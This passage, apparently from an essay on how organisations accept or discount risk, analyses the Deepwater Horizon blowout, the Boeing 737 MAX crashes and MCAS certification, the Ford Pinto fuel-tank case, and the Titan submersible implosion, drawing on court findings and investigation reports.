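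Later in that email, which became notorious, Cocales explained that he would rather repair a bad cement job than have the casing stuck halfway down. Cement jobs often fail and engineers know how to fix them, so he was accepting the risk of a repair, and nothing in the email suggests that he was also accepting the risk of a blowout.

The cement was doubtful. Halliburton planned to lighten it with nitrogen bubbles but was using leftover cement that contained an additive for removing bubbles. According to the Commission, two laboratory tests in February found the foam unstable. Halliburton sent BP one of the results without comment, and there is no evidence that anyone at BP looked at it. A third test failed in April. Halliburton then changed the test conditions and got an arguably good result, but perhaps only after it had pumped the cement. BP knew about the additive and had asked for the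 results, but went ahead without a successful test.

Just before the cementing, the crew had to close a valve near the bottom of the casing by pumping mud through it quickly, but debris blocked the flow. They raised the pressure nine times, eventually reaching about five times the specified level, before something gave way and mud began to flow. Brian Morel, a BP engineer, wrote that he was "still not sure what we blew yet". Guide said to pump the cement. Barbier concluded that the valve had never closed and that the casing had broken near the bottom, so the cement went to the wrong place. The Commission had thought nobody might ever know whether the valve closed.

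A cement log, which uses sound to check the cement around the casing, would have shown the problem. A team was on the rig to run one, but BP sent it home on the morning of 20 April because no cement had leaked into the rock. That was weak evidence of where the cement had gone.

| Decision | What BP saved or gained | Barbier's view of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Drill the last 100 feet | Access to the whole reservoir | First link in the chain |
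| Use a long string | Some initial cost | Reasonable, and not a cause |
| Use 6 centralisers instead of 21 | About 10 hours | Not a cause |
| Pump cement without a good test | Waiting time | Not a cause, since the cement was in the wrong place anyway |
| Skip the cement log | 10 to 12 hours and perhaps $500,000 | A substantial cause |
| Accept the pressure test | Time to investigate, perhaps days of repairs | A substantial cause |

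The Commission listed nine decisions that increased the risk and found that seven of them saved time. It could not say whether anyone had consciously chosen a riskier option because it was cheaper. Barbier, however, thought BP skipped the log mainly to save time and money. The centraliser decision looks the worst in the emails, but it apparently did no harm.

### The negative-pressure test

A negative-pressure test still gave the crew one good chance to discover the bad cement. In this test, a crew replaces some of the mud with seawater, lets the pressure in the drill pipe fall to zero, and closes the pipe. The pressure should then stay at zero if the cement is holding, and a rise means something is leaking in.

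The crew began the test at about 5 pm. They could not get the pressure below 266 pounds per square inch, and it jumped to 1,262 when they closed the pipe. They fixed a leaking seal in the blowout preventer and tried again. The pressure fell to zero, then rose to 773. On the third attempt it fell to zero, then rose to 1,400.

BP's two senior men on the rig, Bob Kaluza and Don Vidrine, later said that Jason Anderson, a Transocean supervisor, had attributed the reading to a "bladder effect", in which heavy mud above the closed seal pressed on it and squeezed the fluid below. Anderson died in the explosion. Barbier suspected that the idea came from Kaluza. No witness at the trial had heard of a bladder effect that could explain such a reading.

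Vidrine had the crew repeat the test on the kill line, a narrow pipe that runs from the rig to the blowout preventer. For 30 minutes they saw no pressure and no flow. Both pipes led to the same well, so they should have shown the same pressure, but the drill pipe still read 1,400 psi. The men relied on the kill line reading and declared the test a success at about 8 pm.

Barbier found that thick fluid had probably clogged the kill line. The fluid contained leftover material for plugging cracks in rock. A few days earlier, BP had decided to use this material to separate the mud from the seawater, which saved the cost of disposing of it as hazardous waste. A contractor had warned BP that the material might block small openings. The decision to save this money probably helped to produce the reassuring reading.

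At 8:52 pm Vidrine telephoned Mark Hafle, BP's senior drilling engineer in Houston. According to notes of an interview with Hafle, he told Vidrine that a proper test could not show pressure on the drill pipe and none on the kill line. Vidrine said he was satisfied, and Hafle did not press him further, although he had expected a poor cement job. Barbier calculated that after the call they still had 36 minutes to close the well before gas got past the blowout preventer. At 9:14 Vidrine had the pumps restarted to send in more seawater. The crew missed two further rises in pressure. At about 9:30 they noticed another odd reading and stopped the pumps, but they did not try to close the well until mud was spraying onto the rig. The first explosion came at 9:49.

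BP's investigators knew about the telephone call and left it out of their report. Barbier inferred that they wanted to spare BP further blame.

The men on the rig almost certainly believed the well was safe, since unlike Merck's managers, they would be among the first to die if they were wrong. Kaluza was still defending the bladder effect in an email five days after the explosion, to which a BP vice president replied with more than 500 question marks. The Commission thought the men had assumed the well could not be leaking and looked for explanations until they had convinced themselves. They had no written procedure for reading the test and no rule requiring them to call shore about confusing results. One expert at the trial said that when results are confusing, "the tie goes to the failed test". The men instead treated the test as passed, much as doubts in the Challenger teleconference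 were resolved in favor of launching.

### Why the blowout preventer did not work

The explosion cut the rig's connection to the seabed, so the deadman system should have closed the blind shear ram. According to Barbier, it failed because one of its two control units had a weak battery and the other had a valve coil wired backwards. The ram closed only on 22 April, when a robot submarine triggered it. By then the drill pipe had moved to one side, and the blades could not cut all the way through it.

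The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, also found faulty wiring and a dead battery, but it concluded that the ram did close on the night of the explosion (Offshore, *Buckled pipe at core of Macondo event says US Chemical Safety Board*, 2014). The pipe had already buckled, so the blades punctured it without sealing the well. WorkBoat's *Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer failed due to unrecognized pipe buckling, report says* explains that the buckling probably began while the crew was trying to control the blowout, through effective compression, in which a large difference between the pressures inside and outside a pipe can bend it even if nothing is pushing on its ends. The agency's announcement, *CSB Board Approves Final Report Finding Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer Failed* (2014), describes the offshore industry as still largely unaware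 of this.

If the agency is right, the buckling was an undetected risk, and even a perfectly maintained blowout preventer might have failed. On Barbier's account, proper maintenance would probably have prevented the spill. The battery is harder to class as an undetected risk, because Transocean's staff learned in February 2010 that nobody had changed it since 2007, although company policy was to change it every year. They tried to check its charge but couldn't while the device was on the seabed, and apparently did nothing more. Whichever account is right, the deadman system could act only after the explosion, so its failure made the spill much worse but did not cause the blowout.

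### The near miss in the North Sea

Four months earlier, on 23 December 2009, another Transocean rig nearly had the same accident. Offshore Engineer's *Sedco 711* describes how a valve deep in a Shell well passed a negative-pressure test, then failed while the crew was replacing mud with seawater. Mud sprayed onto the rig, but the crew closed the well in time.

Transocean prepared a presentation warning that "tested barriers can fail" and that the successful test had made the crew less alert to that risk. On 14 April it sent a milder advisory to some of its North Sea rigs. By Transocean's account, neither document reached the *Deepwater Horizon*. The company later argued that the incident was irrelevant because it involved a different barrier and a later stage of work on the well. The Commission called these differences largely cosmetic, but Transocean's focus on them may explain why it did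 not share the lesson with crews who were still drilling.

Fox News' *Safety Warning Preceded Gulf Rig Blast* (2015) gives a different account of what the crew received, reporting that Transocean warned them in a ten-page advisory on 5 April, "Do not be complacent". If so, the warning reached the rig but did not change how anyone read the test.

### What the judge had to decide

American law sets higher fines for an oil spill that results from gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Barbier therefore had to define several degrees of fault:

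- *Negligence* is a failure to take reasonable care.
- *Gross negligence* is an extreme departure from the care that the situation requires, and a more dangerous situation requires more care.
- *Wilful misconduct* means intending harm or acting recklessly.

Recklessness has two forms. In the first, a person knows facts that make serious harm likely and goes ahead, either consciously disregarding the danger or indifferent to it. In the second, the person knows those facts but does not realise how great the danger is, although a reasonable person would.

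BP argued that gross negligence also requires recklessness. Barbier disagreed but found that BP had been reckless, so its conduct met either definition. He found Transocean and Halliburton negligent. vLex's *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Legal Update* puts BP's share of the fault at 67 per cent and Transocean's at 30 per cent, which leaves 3 per cent for Halliburton.

According to JD Supra's *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Legal Update*, Barbier rejected BP's further argument that a company is responsible only for acts it authorised or later approved. In November 2014 he refused BP's request to reconsider the ruling, as Burr & Forman's *Judge Barbier Denies BP Attempt to Limit Clean Water Act Fines* reports. The case went to the appeals court the next month.

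The law treats both consciously disregarding a danger and failing to realise an obvious one as reckless. The first is close to accepted risk and the second is an unreasonable kind of discounted risk, so the finding of recklessness does not show which applied to BP. Negligence can also cover an undetected risk, if a careful person would have looked for it. Barbier's detailed findings are therefore more useful for sorting the case than his legal labels. He wrote that BP "knowingly accepted" the risk of using six centralisers, but he treated the pressure test result as misinterpreted.

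### How tolerable risks added up

Each shortcut seemed tolerable partly because other safeguards remained. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cement fails in 1 well in 20, the crew misreads the test of bad cement 1 time in 100, and the blowout preventer fails 1 time in 50. If these failures are independent, all three happen in 1 well in 100,000. If shortcuts and poor maintenance raise the three figures to 1 in 4, 1 in 10 and 1 in 5, all three happen in 1 well in 200. No single risk has grown more than tenfold, but the combined risk is 500 times greater.

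The Commission found no sign that BP's engineers had formally assessed even the combined risks to the cement. Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents also deals with small faults that combine, but the Commission thought this accident was avoidable.

Under the baseline rule, Deepwater Horizon was a discounted risk. The last clear chance to prevent the blowout came after the test and Hafle's call, when the men on the rig decided to carry on replacing the mud. They had the evidence in front of them and thought it harmless. The case of the engineers on shore is closer to accepted risk, because they knew they might get bad cement. But they relied on later checks to catch it, and told the men running the test very little about how doubtful the cement was.

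## The Boeing 737 MAX: what was known before each crash

Boeing relied on pilots to cope if a new piece of software on the 737 MAX went wrong, but it had not told most of them that the software existed. The first crash, on 29 October 2018, killed all 189 people on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The second, on 10 March 2019, killed all 157 people on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa.

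Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew much more before the second crash than before the first, so the two crashes need to be classified separately. Much of the evidence comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it and were clearly angry with Boeing, but they quoted the company's emails and test records at length and included Boeing's replies.

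### Why Boeing added MCAS

In 2011 Boeing was losing ground to a new version of the Airbus A320 that burned less fuel. Boeing thought it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it put bigger engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. The 737 sits so close to the ground that the new engines would not fit in the old position, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up.

This changed how the aircraft handled at a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. In one test manoeuvre at a high angle, the pilots' control column went slack, but FAA rules required its resistance to change smoothly. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but these did not work well enough, so it turned to software. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, moved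 the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when a sensor showed a high angle of attack.

The first version of MCAS worked only at high speed, in conditions that airline flights rarely meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In early 2016, test pilots found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if something failed.

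The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. Birds and boarding bridges sometimes hit these sensors, and CNN counted 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that had failed or needed attention. If the sensor in use wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS would push the nose down, and could do so repeatedly. Boeing had already built a more cautious version of MCAS for an Air Force tanker. It used two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and let the pilot turn it off by pulling back on the stick.

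### Why one sensor seemed enough

Aircraft engineers rate each possible failure by its worst likely effect. A "catastrophic" failure is expected to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft, and the rating below it is "hazardous". Under FAA guidance, no single broken part should be able to cause a catastrophic failure. Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation below catastrophic, which allowed MCAS to use only one sensor.

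That rating depended on pilots reacting quickly. Boeing assumed they would treat the problem as a *runaway stabiliser* and stop it within about four seconds. In this familiar fault, the motor drives the stabiliser by itself, and pilots can cut the motor's power with two switches.

Boeing tested this in a simulator in November 2012. One pilot, with good teamwork, reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than ten and called the result "catastrophic", because it was too late to stop the aircraft from going too fast. The engineer who reported the tests asked whether pilots trained on MCAS would react quickly enough, or whether Boeing should assume some would not and use the higher rating. Boeing kept the lower rating, and repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018.

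The test does not show that Boeing expected crashes. Only one pilot reacted slowly, during a demanding manoeuvre, and Boeing could cite the other pilot's four-second reaction. But test pilots are presumably better than most at handling a strange fault, and the engineer had asked about pilots who knew about MCAS, whereas most airline pilots did not know about it.

The four-second assumption was also poorly supported. An international panel of aviation regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, could not find any studies behind the FAA's guidance on reaction times. Boeing's simulator tests left out the other effects of a bad sensor, which makes the control column shake and triggers false warnings about speed and altitude. On the accident flights, the pilots had to work out what was wrong while all of this was happening at once.

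### The questions Boeing's engineers asked

In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". In June 2016, after the redesign, a test pilot found that MCAS kept undoing his adjustments to the stabiliser. The same engineer raised concerns about this too. When somebody asked what a faulty sensor would do, a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS "shuts down immediately". Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. The answer was that it probably wasn't, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", which is more or less what happened in both crashes.

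Engineers and test pilots met on 22 June 2016 and decided that a false sensor reading did not call for a redesign, because other systems would react to it and the effect of MCAS was small in comparison. Boeing later explained that the group had expected crews to manage with well-understood techniques. The group also judged that repeated MCAS activations would be no worse than a single one. Indonesian investigators later found in a simulator that the control column became too heavy to move after two activations if the pilot did not counter them.

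### What the FAA was not told

The FAA lets some of Boeing's own employees, called authorised representatives, check designs on its behalf. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. The agency at first kept approval of two safety analyses covering MCAS, but handed both to Boeing in the last few months before certifying the aircraft in March 2017. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied said they felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

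The engineer who asked about the single sensor was one of these representatives. At least four of them knew of the ten-second result. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and Boeing said no rule had required it to share the result.

Boeing also had reasons to make MCAS sound unimportant. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA made pilots of older 737s train for it in a simulator. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. They wrote in their notes that presenting it as new might bring "greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative approved the plan.

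On 30 March 2016, a few hours after programme leaders approved the stronger MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. He wrote that it operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The FAA official who approved this did not know about the redesign, and the committee's staff could not establish whether Forkner did. That August, the FAA provisionally accepted that pilots of older 737s needed only computer-based training, which it thought would take about two hours.

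Boeing denies hiding MCAS. It says it told the FAA about the system by name many times and described it as new, and that FAA staff watched the expanded version during flight tests. This is compatible with the main criticism, because the regulators' panel found that separate groups at the FAA had each received fragments of the information, which made it hard for anyone there to see what MCAS could do.

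Knowledge was uneven inside Boeing too. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, approved the redesign without knowing several basic facts about the system.

| Fact about MCAS | Engineers working on it | Teal | FAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| It could act at low speed and move the stabiliser further | Knew | Knew | Some staff knew, but not the official who approved the manual |
| It relied on one sensor | Knew | Did not know | Certification documents did not make it clear |
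| It could activate repeatedly | Knew, and judged it safe | Did not know | Representative's concerns not passed on |
| A test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react | Several knew | Did not know | No record that Boeing shared it |

### The Lion Air crash

The day before the Lion Air crash, a mechanic in Denpasar fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to the aircraft. On the flight to Jakarta that followed, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to use the cut-out switches, and they landed safely. A full report of this near miss could have saved the next flight, but the captain recorded only the warnings he had seen and left out the stabiliser problem and the use of the switches. The next crew fought more than 20 MCAS activations before they lost control.

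The MAX was supposed to alert pilots when its two sensors disagreed, which might have helped the crew, but the alert did not work on more than 80 per cent of the fleet. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020. It did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the Lion Air crash, and the manual it gave Lion Air in August 2018 still described the alert as if it worked.

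People disagree about how much blame belongs to the airline. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and the European Union banned it from 2007 to 2016. The mechanic's photographs of the repair showed a different aircraft, so investigators rejected them. The FAA later shut down the Florida company that had rebuilt the sensor. But the captain and first officer had each flown 737s for more than 4,000 hours. Dan Carey, the president of the American Airlines pilots' union, called it "presumptuous" to claim that American crews would have done better.

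Better maintenance or a fuller logbook could well have prevented this crash, but they would not have changed MCAS. Sensors fail at well-run airlines too, so a safe design has to allow for that. The Indonesian investigators also criticised MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and the decision not to tell pilots about the system.

The engineers and test pilots who met in June 2016 discounted the risk. They considered a false reading and repeated activation, and judged that pilots would cope. They made this judgement before the MAX had carried any passengers, whereas NASA's normalisation of deviance developed over years of successful flights. For Teal, who signed off the design, the danger was largely undetected. It was also largely undetected for the FAA, unless we count the authorised representatives, who acted in its name but worked for Boeing. Nobody who could have refused the certificate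 seems to have heard the representatives' concerns.

Boeing had a strong financial motive to avoid simulator training and play down MCAS, and it did both, so it may have knowingly accepted the risk. But the engineers' emails suggest they thought the aircraft was safe. Two crashes and a long grounding were also obviously worse for Boeing than paying for a second sensor input or giving Southwest its discount.

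### The FAA's estimate of future crashes

Boeing and the FAA knew from the Lion Air crash that one bad sensor could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. Both documents warned of the danger and referred pilots to the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, but neither mentioned MCAS. The FAA had named the system in a draft and then deleted the reference. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after some had asked about it.

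The FAA then estimated how dangerous the MAX would be if nobody fixed MCAS. It finished the analysis on 3 December, according to FlightGlobal. Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) reports an estimate of 15.4 fatal accidents, assuming a fleet of 4,800 aircraft over about 45 years. The FAA expected more than 2,900 deaths. Peter DeFazio, the Democrat who chaired the House committee, said that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten or fewer fatal accidents, and asked why the FAA had not grounded the MAX at once.

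The estimate of 15.4 crashes over 45 years makes the FAA's decision to let the MAX keep flying look worse than it was. Boeing was already working on new software for MCAS, so the relevant risk was that of a crash before the fix was ready. Spreading 15.4 crashes over 4,800 aircraft and 45 years gives one crash for every 14,000 years of flying by a single aircraft. At that rate, if 400 MAXs flew for the 14 weeks between the analysis and the Ethiopian crash, the chance of a crash in those weeks was about 1 in 130. This figure is rough, and the true one would be somewhat higher if the FAA allowed for the fleet growing and then shrinking.

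The estimate fitted badly with the crash that had already happened. At the time of the Lion Air crash, airlines had about 250 MAXs at most, and the first had entered service only 17 months earlier. Even if all 250 had been flying the whole time, the FAA's rate would have given a 1-in-40 chance of a crash by then. One crash is not much data, and the FAA did the calculation only because there had been one. But if a model implies that the accident that prompted it was very unlikely, somebody should check the model's assumptions.

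A panel of the National Academies of Sciences later reviewed the FAA's method and made 13 recommendations for improving it. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* says the FAA declined to discuss the MAX analysis with the panel.

### Why the MAX kept flying

The FAA thought its warning to pilots was enough for the time being. Steve Dickson, who later led the agency, defended the decision on those grounds when Congress examined it in December 2019, Aerospace America reports. The FAA also said repeatedly between the crashes that it lacked the data to justify grounding the aircraft.

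The plan made some sense, because the crew on the flight before the Lion Air crash had used the switches and survived, and the directive passed some of what they had learned to other pilots. But that crew had needed a third pilot to tell them what to do. The plan still assumed that pilots would react quickly and correctly amid many false warnings, as they had failed to do in the Lion Air crash.

The FAA also had new reasons to doubt the aircraft. In December Boeing admitted that it had not tested in a simulator how pilots would be affected by a combination of failures leading to unintended MCAS activation, and that it had not redone its failure analysis after the 2016 redesign. An FAA review in February found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but no breach of FAA rules. Meanwhile, Boeing argued that it had been right to leave MCAS out of the manual and that pilots needed only to read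 about it. On 1 March, nine days before the Ethiopian aircraft crashed, the FAA warned Boeing that reading might not be enough training.

The Ethiopian pilots did use the cut-out switches, according to Ethiopia's preliminary report. They then could not move the stabiliser by hand, and power apparently came back on before MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time. Their actions are still disputed. The captain had 5,500 hours on 737s but had reportedly not used the airline's MAX simulator. A whistleblower accused Ethiopian Airlines of faulty repairs and false records, though the aircraft had no known technical problems before the flight. The US National Transportation Safety Board later argued that a bird had probably struck the sensor and that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to the crew's performance. Even if the board is right, bird strikes are common, and the directive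 was supposed to prepare ordinary crews for their effects.

China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the United States did. Fox Business' *Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns* quotes the FAA as saying it completed a second risk analysis on 12 March, while investigators worked overnight on satellite data from the flight. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March.

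### Discounted or accepted?

The second crash comes closer to accepted risk than the first. The FAA believed the hazard was serious, since it had issued an emergency directive and predicted thousands of deaths if nobody fixed MCAS. But it let the MAX keep flying, which spared airlines and Boeing a costly grounding.

Discounted risk still seems the better label, because it covers dangers that decision-makers think they have dealt with. The FAA thought its remedy would control this one for the few months it needed. It accepted the remaining risk, as regulators do with every aircraft they allow to fly, but it wrongly thought the remedy had made that risk small. The officials who put the Comet back into service in 1954 made a similar mistake, but unlike the FAA, they did not know what had caused the crash they were trying to keep from recurring.

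It is less clear who at the FAA weighed the estimate. Ali Bahrami, its head of aviation safety, told House investigators a year later that he was not familiar with the details of the analysis. If he also didn't know about it at the time, then one of the people best placed to act on the FAA's most alarming evidence did not have it.

### The prosecution of Boeing

In January 2021 the Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, but agreed to defer the prosecution for three years. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, and admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. In 2022 a jury acquitted Forkner, the only individual charged.

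In May 2024 the department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up a proper programme to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed in July to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the deal in December, partly because of its terms for choosing an independent monitor. In May 2025 the department agreed to drop the case in return for about $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and spending on safety. The judge dismissed the case that November at the government's request, though he disagreed with dropping it (Wicho, 2025, *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*).

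Boeing was charged with deceiving the officials who set pilot training. Like Merck's guilty plea, Boeing's admission does not show that the company believed its product was dangerous, because a company can mislead a regulator to avoid an expense it thinks is unnecessary.

By August 2026 Boeing was facing a third federal jury in Illinois in the families' civil cases over the Ethiopian crash, according to Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial*. Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash* reports that a jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer.

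## The Ford Pinto and the Titan submersible: were these risks knowingly accepted?

The people in charge at NASA, BP and Boeing mostly seem to have convinced themselves that they had the danger under control, and the evidence about Merck is mixed. In a clear case of accepted risk, decision-makers believe there is a serious danger and go ahead anyway. The Ford Pinto and the *Titan* are often described this way. The Pinto was a small car of the 1970s that caught fire when hit from behind, and the *Titan* was a submersible that imploded in 2023 on its way to the wreck of the *Titanic*.

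### The Pinto's fuel tank

Ford began selling the Pinto in 1970. According to the law professor Richard Epstein, critics said Ford had rushed the car out to meet targets of under 2,000 pounds in weight and under $2,000 in price. Like most American cars of the time, the Pinto had its fuel tank behind the rear axle. But its rear end was short and weak, so a collision could push the tank forward onto the axle. According to the law firm Beasley Allen, metal studs on the axle could then puncture the tank.

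Ford's own crash tests showed the Pinto's fuel tank failing at 21 miles an hour. A California appeals court described the tests in 1981, when it upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages against the company. A moving barrier drove the tanks of prototypes forward and punctured them. When a production Pinto hit a fixed wall, the filler pipe tore out and a bolt pierced the tank. Cars with a rubber bladder inside the tank did not leak from punctures in the wall test, and cars with the tank above the axle passed at 31 miles an hour.

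The wall test was severe, because a car that hits a wall at 21 miles an hour absorbs about as much energy as a parked car hit by an identical one at 42, when the two cars share the crushing. But Pintos also burned in slower crashes. *Pinto Madness* (1977), the Mother Jones article that made the car notorious, describes a woman whose Pinto stalled as she joined a highway. Another car hit it at 28 miles an hour, and the Pinto's tank ruptured and the Pinto exploded.

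### What the memorandum calculated

The most famous evidence against Ford is an internal memorandum comparing the cost of preventing fuel leaks with the deaths and injuries this would avoid. Mother Jones (1977) printed the figures.

| Item | Number | Dollars each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths avoided | 180 | 200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries avoided | 180 | 67,000 | $12.1 million |
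| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | 700 | $1.5 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.5 million |
| Cars and light trucks to modify | 12.5 million | 11 | $137.5 million |

The cost is nearly three times the benefit, so on these figures the change was not worth making. The result depends heavily on the value placed on a life. With the other figures held constant, the benefit would have matched the cost at about $690,000 per death, rather than the $200,000 used. That $200,000 came from the federal road safety agency and consisted mostly of lost earnings. A breakdown reproduced by AGSM, an Australian business school, includes $10,000 for the victim's pain and suffering and $900 for the funeral.

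AGSM's page then says that Ford used this analysis to decide against modifying the Pinto. Gary Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, showed in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that this is wrong. Ford wrote the memorandum for the road safety agency, to argue against a proposed regulation on fuel leaks in rollovers. The heading that Mother Jones printed above the figures names a "Static Rollover Test". The memorandum did not deal with rear-end collisions. Its 12.5 million vehicles were a year's sales for the whole American industry, several times the number of Pintos ever built. Ford wrote it in 1973, when the Pinto had been on sale for about three years, so it can't have been the basis of the design.

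Schwartz also thought the Pinto was less of a firetrap than its reputation suggests. Its overall death rate was about average for a small car, although its record in rear-end fires was worse than average. Mother Jones had estimated at least 500 deaths from burning Pintos, while the road safety agency found 27 deaths in rear-end fires.

### Did Ford accept the risk?

Even without the memorandum, some evidence suggests that Ford knowingly accepted a risk. It had the crash tests, and it knew of several fixes that cost a few dollars per car. The California court also cited an April 1971 Ford report that recommended delaying the addition of bladders or protective padding to the tanks of its cars, including the Pinto, from 1974 until 1976. The delay would save $20.9 million. A former Ford engineering executive testified that senior managers knew about the test results when they approved the Pinto.

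The recommendation to delay is better evidence than the memorandum, because it concerns the right danger and a decision Ford actually faced. The people who recommended the delay must have understood that some tanks would leak in the meantime. But they may not have thought the Pinto was unusually dangerous. All carmakers sell cars they could make safer for more money, and other small cars of the time had similar tanks.

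Ford's staff also did not react to the first reports of fires as if they had been expecting a scandal. From 1973, the company's recall office received reports of Pintos burning after low-speed collisions. According to Wikipedia, its recall group reviewed the reports twice and found no reason to act. In 1980 an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over the deaths of three young women in a Pinto.

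Ford probably accepted a risk when it delayed the fixes, but it was a fairly ordinary one. Its managers accepted that a few people would die in crashes they might have survived in a more expensive car. If anyone at Ford suspected that the Pinto was more dangerous than its rivals, the company seems to have discounted that suspicion.

### A submersible made of carbon fibre

The *Titan* looks at first like a much clearer case of knowingly accepted risk than the Pinto. On 18 June 2023 it imploded at a depth of about 3,350 metres, killing all five people aboard, including Stockton Rush, the chief executive of OceanGate, which built the submersible.

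Most deep-diving submersibles have a spherical hull of steel or titanium, because that shape spreads the pressure evenly. The *Titan*'s hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder, five inches thick, with titanium rings glued to its ends and titanium domes bolted to the rings. OceanGate never checked that the finished cylinder was as strong as its designers had assumed, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*. The company therefore did not know how many dives the hull would survive.

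Several people warned Rush about this approach, and the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) gives the fullest account. In January 2018 David Lochridge, the director of marine operations, inspected the first *Titan* and listed 26 components that needed attention. At a two-hour meeting, which Rush recorded, Lochridge argued for more tests of the hull. Rush said Lochridge's idea of the correct way to do things was "fundamentally opposite" to his own, and OceanGate fired Lochridge four days later. Lochridge complained to the federal workplace safety agency. OceanGate sued him, and he withdrew the complaint that December, before the overloaded agency had begun to investigate. He later testified, "I knew that hull would fail" (Deliso, 2025, *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight*).

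In March 2018, submersible experts from the Marine Technology Society drafted a letter warning Rush that OceanGate's "experimental" approach could have results ranging "from minor to catastrophic". The society never formally sent it, but Rush saw a draft and phoned the committee's chairman to complain.

In April 2019 an experienced submersible operator heard loud cracking on a test dive in the Bahamas and told Rush that a flaw might be spreading. OceanGate's director of engineering refused to approve that summer's trip to the *Titanic*, and in May an inspection found a large crack in the submersible's first hull. Rush suggested repairing it within three weeks. OceanGate retired the hull only after tests in a pressure chamber confirmed that it was unfit for deep dives. The company also fired the director, and it told customers that it had cancelled the trip because of a problem with the support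 ship.

OceanGate also avoided outside checks. Shipowners can ask a *classification society*, a private body that sets construction standards, to inspect a vessel during construction. OceanGate had planned to do this but gave up in 2018. Former staff told investigators that Rush was short of money and thought the process would take too long, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025). OceanGate never registered the *Titan* in any country, and it called its passengers "mission specialists", which the Coast Guard considered a way around the rules for passenger vessels. An employee who was also in the Coast Guard Reserve warned Rush that the planned dives would be illegal. The employee testified that Rush said he would "buy a congressman" if the Coast Guard became a problem.

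### The bang on dive 80

OceanGate built a second hull and relied on sensors to detect when that hull was failing. Microphones picked up the sound of breaking fibres, and strain gauges measured how much the hull deformed. Rush set the alarm levels himself, and none of his employees could explain how he had chosen them. An engineer who had worked with OceanGate said the system could help determine whether the hull was fit for another dive, but was not designed to predict a collapse during one.

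On 15 July 2022 the *Titan* was returning from the *Titanic* on its 80th dive, counting those made with its first hull. Near the surface, the people aboard heard a bang, which one of them compared to an explosion. A crew in a small boat above heard it too. Only five of the eight microphones were working, but all five recorded a very loud noise, and several strain readings jumped at the same moment.

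Investigators think that layers of the carbon fibre had separated. Before the bang, the strain on the hull rose in a straight line as the *Titan* went deeper. On the next three dives, the strain at several places on the hull followed a curve in shallow water, as if the hull had become less stiff. The wreckage also showed separated layers, with dust where they had rubbed together. OceanGate had all the strain data but plotted it against time instead of depth, which hid the change.

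Rush said the bang was probably just the *Titan* shifting in its frame. His director of engineering, a software engineer by background, had noticed the jump in the strain readings and told him. Staff looked over the outside, where a coating hid most of the hull, but did not remove the lining to look inside. A contractor who kept asking about the noise testified that another director told her she lacked an "explorer mindset", which the director denied. The *Titan* dived to the *Titanic* again four days after the bang.

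OceanGate left the submersible outdoors in Newfoundland for most of the following winter, without a cover that would have cost 1,750 Canadian dollars. The director of engineering wanted to ship it home and inspect the hull, but was told there was no money. He left, and Rush did not replace him. Titan imploded on its first deep dive of 2023.

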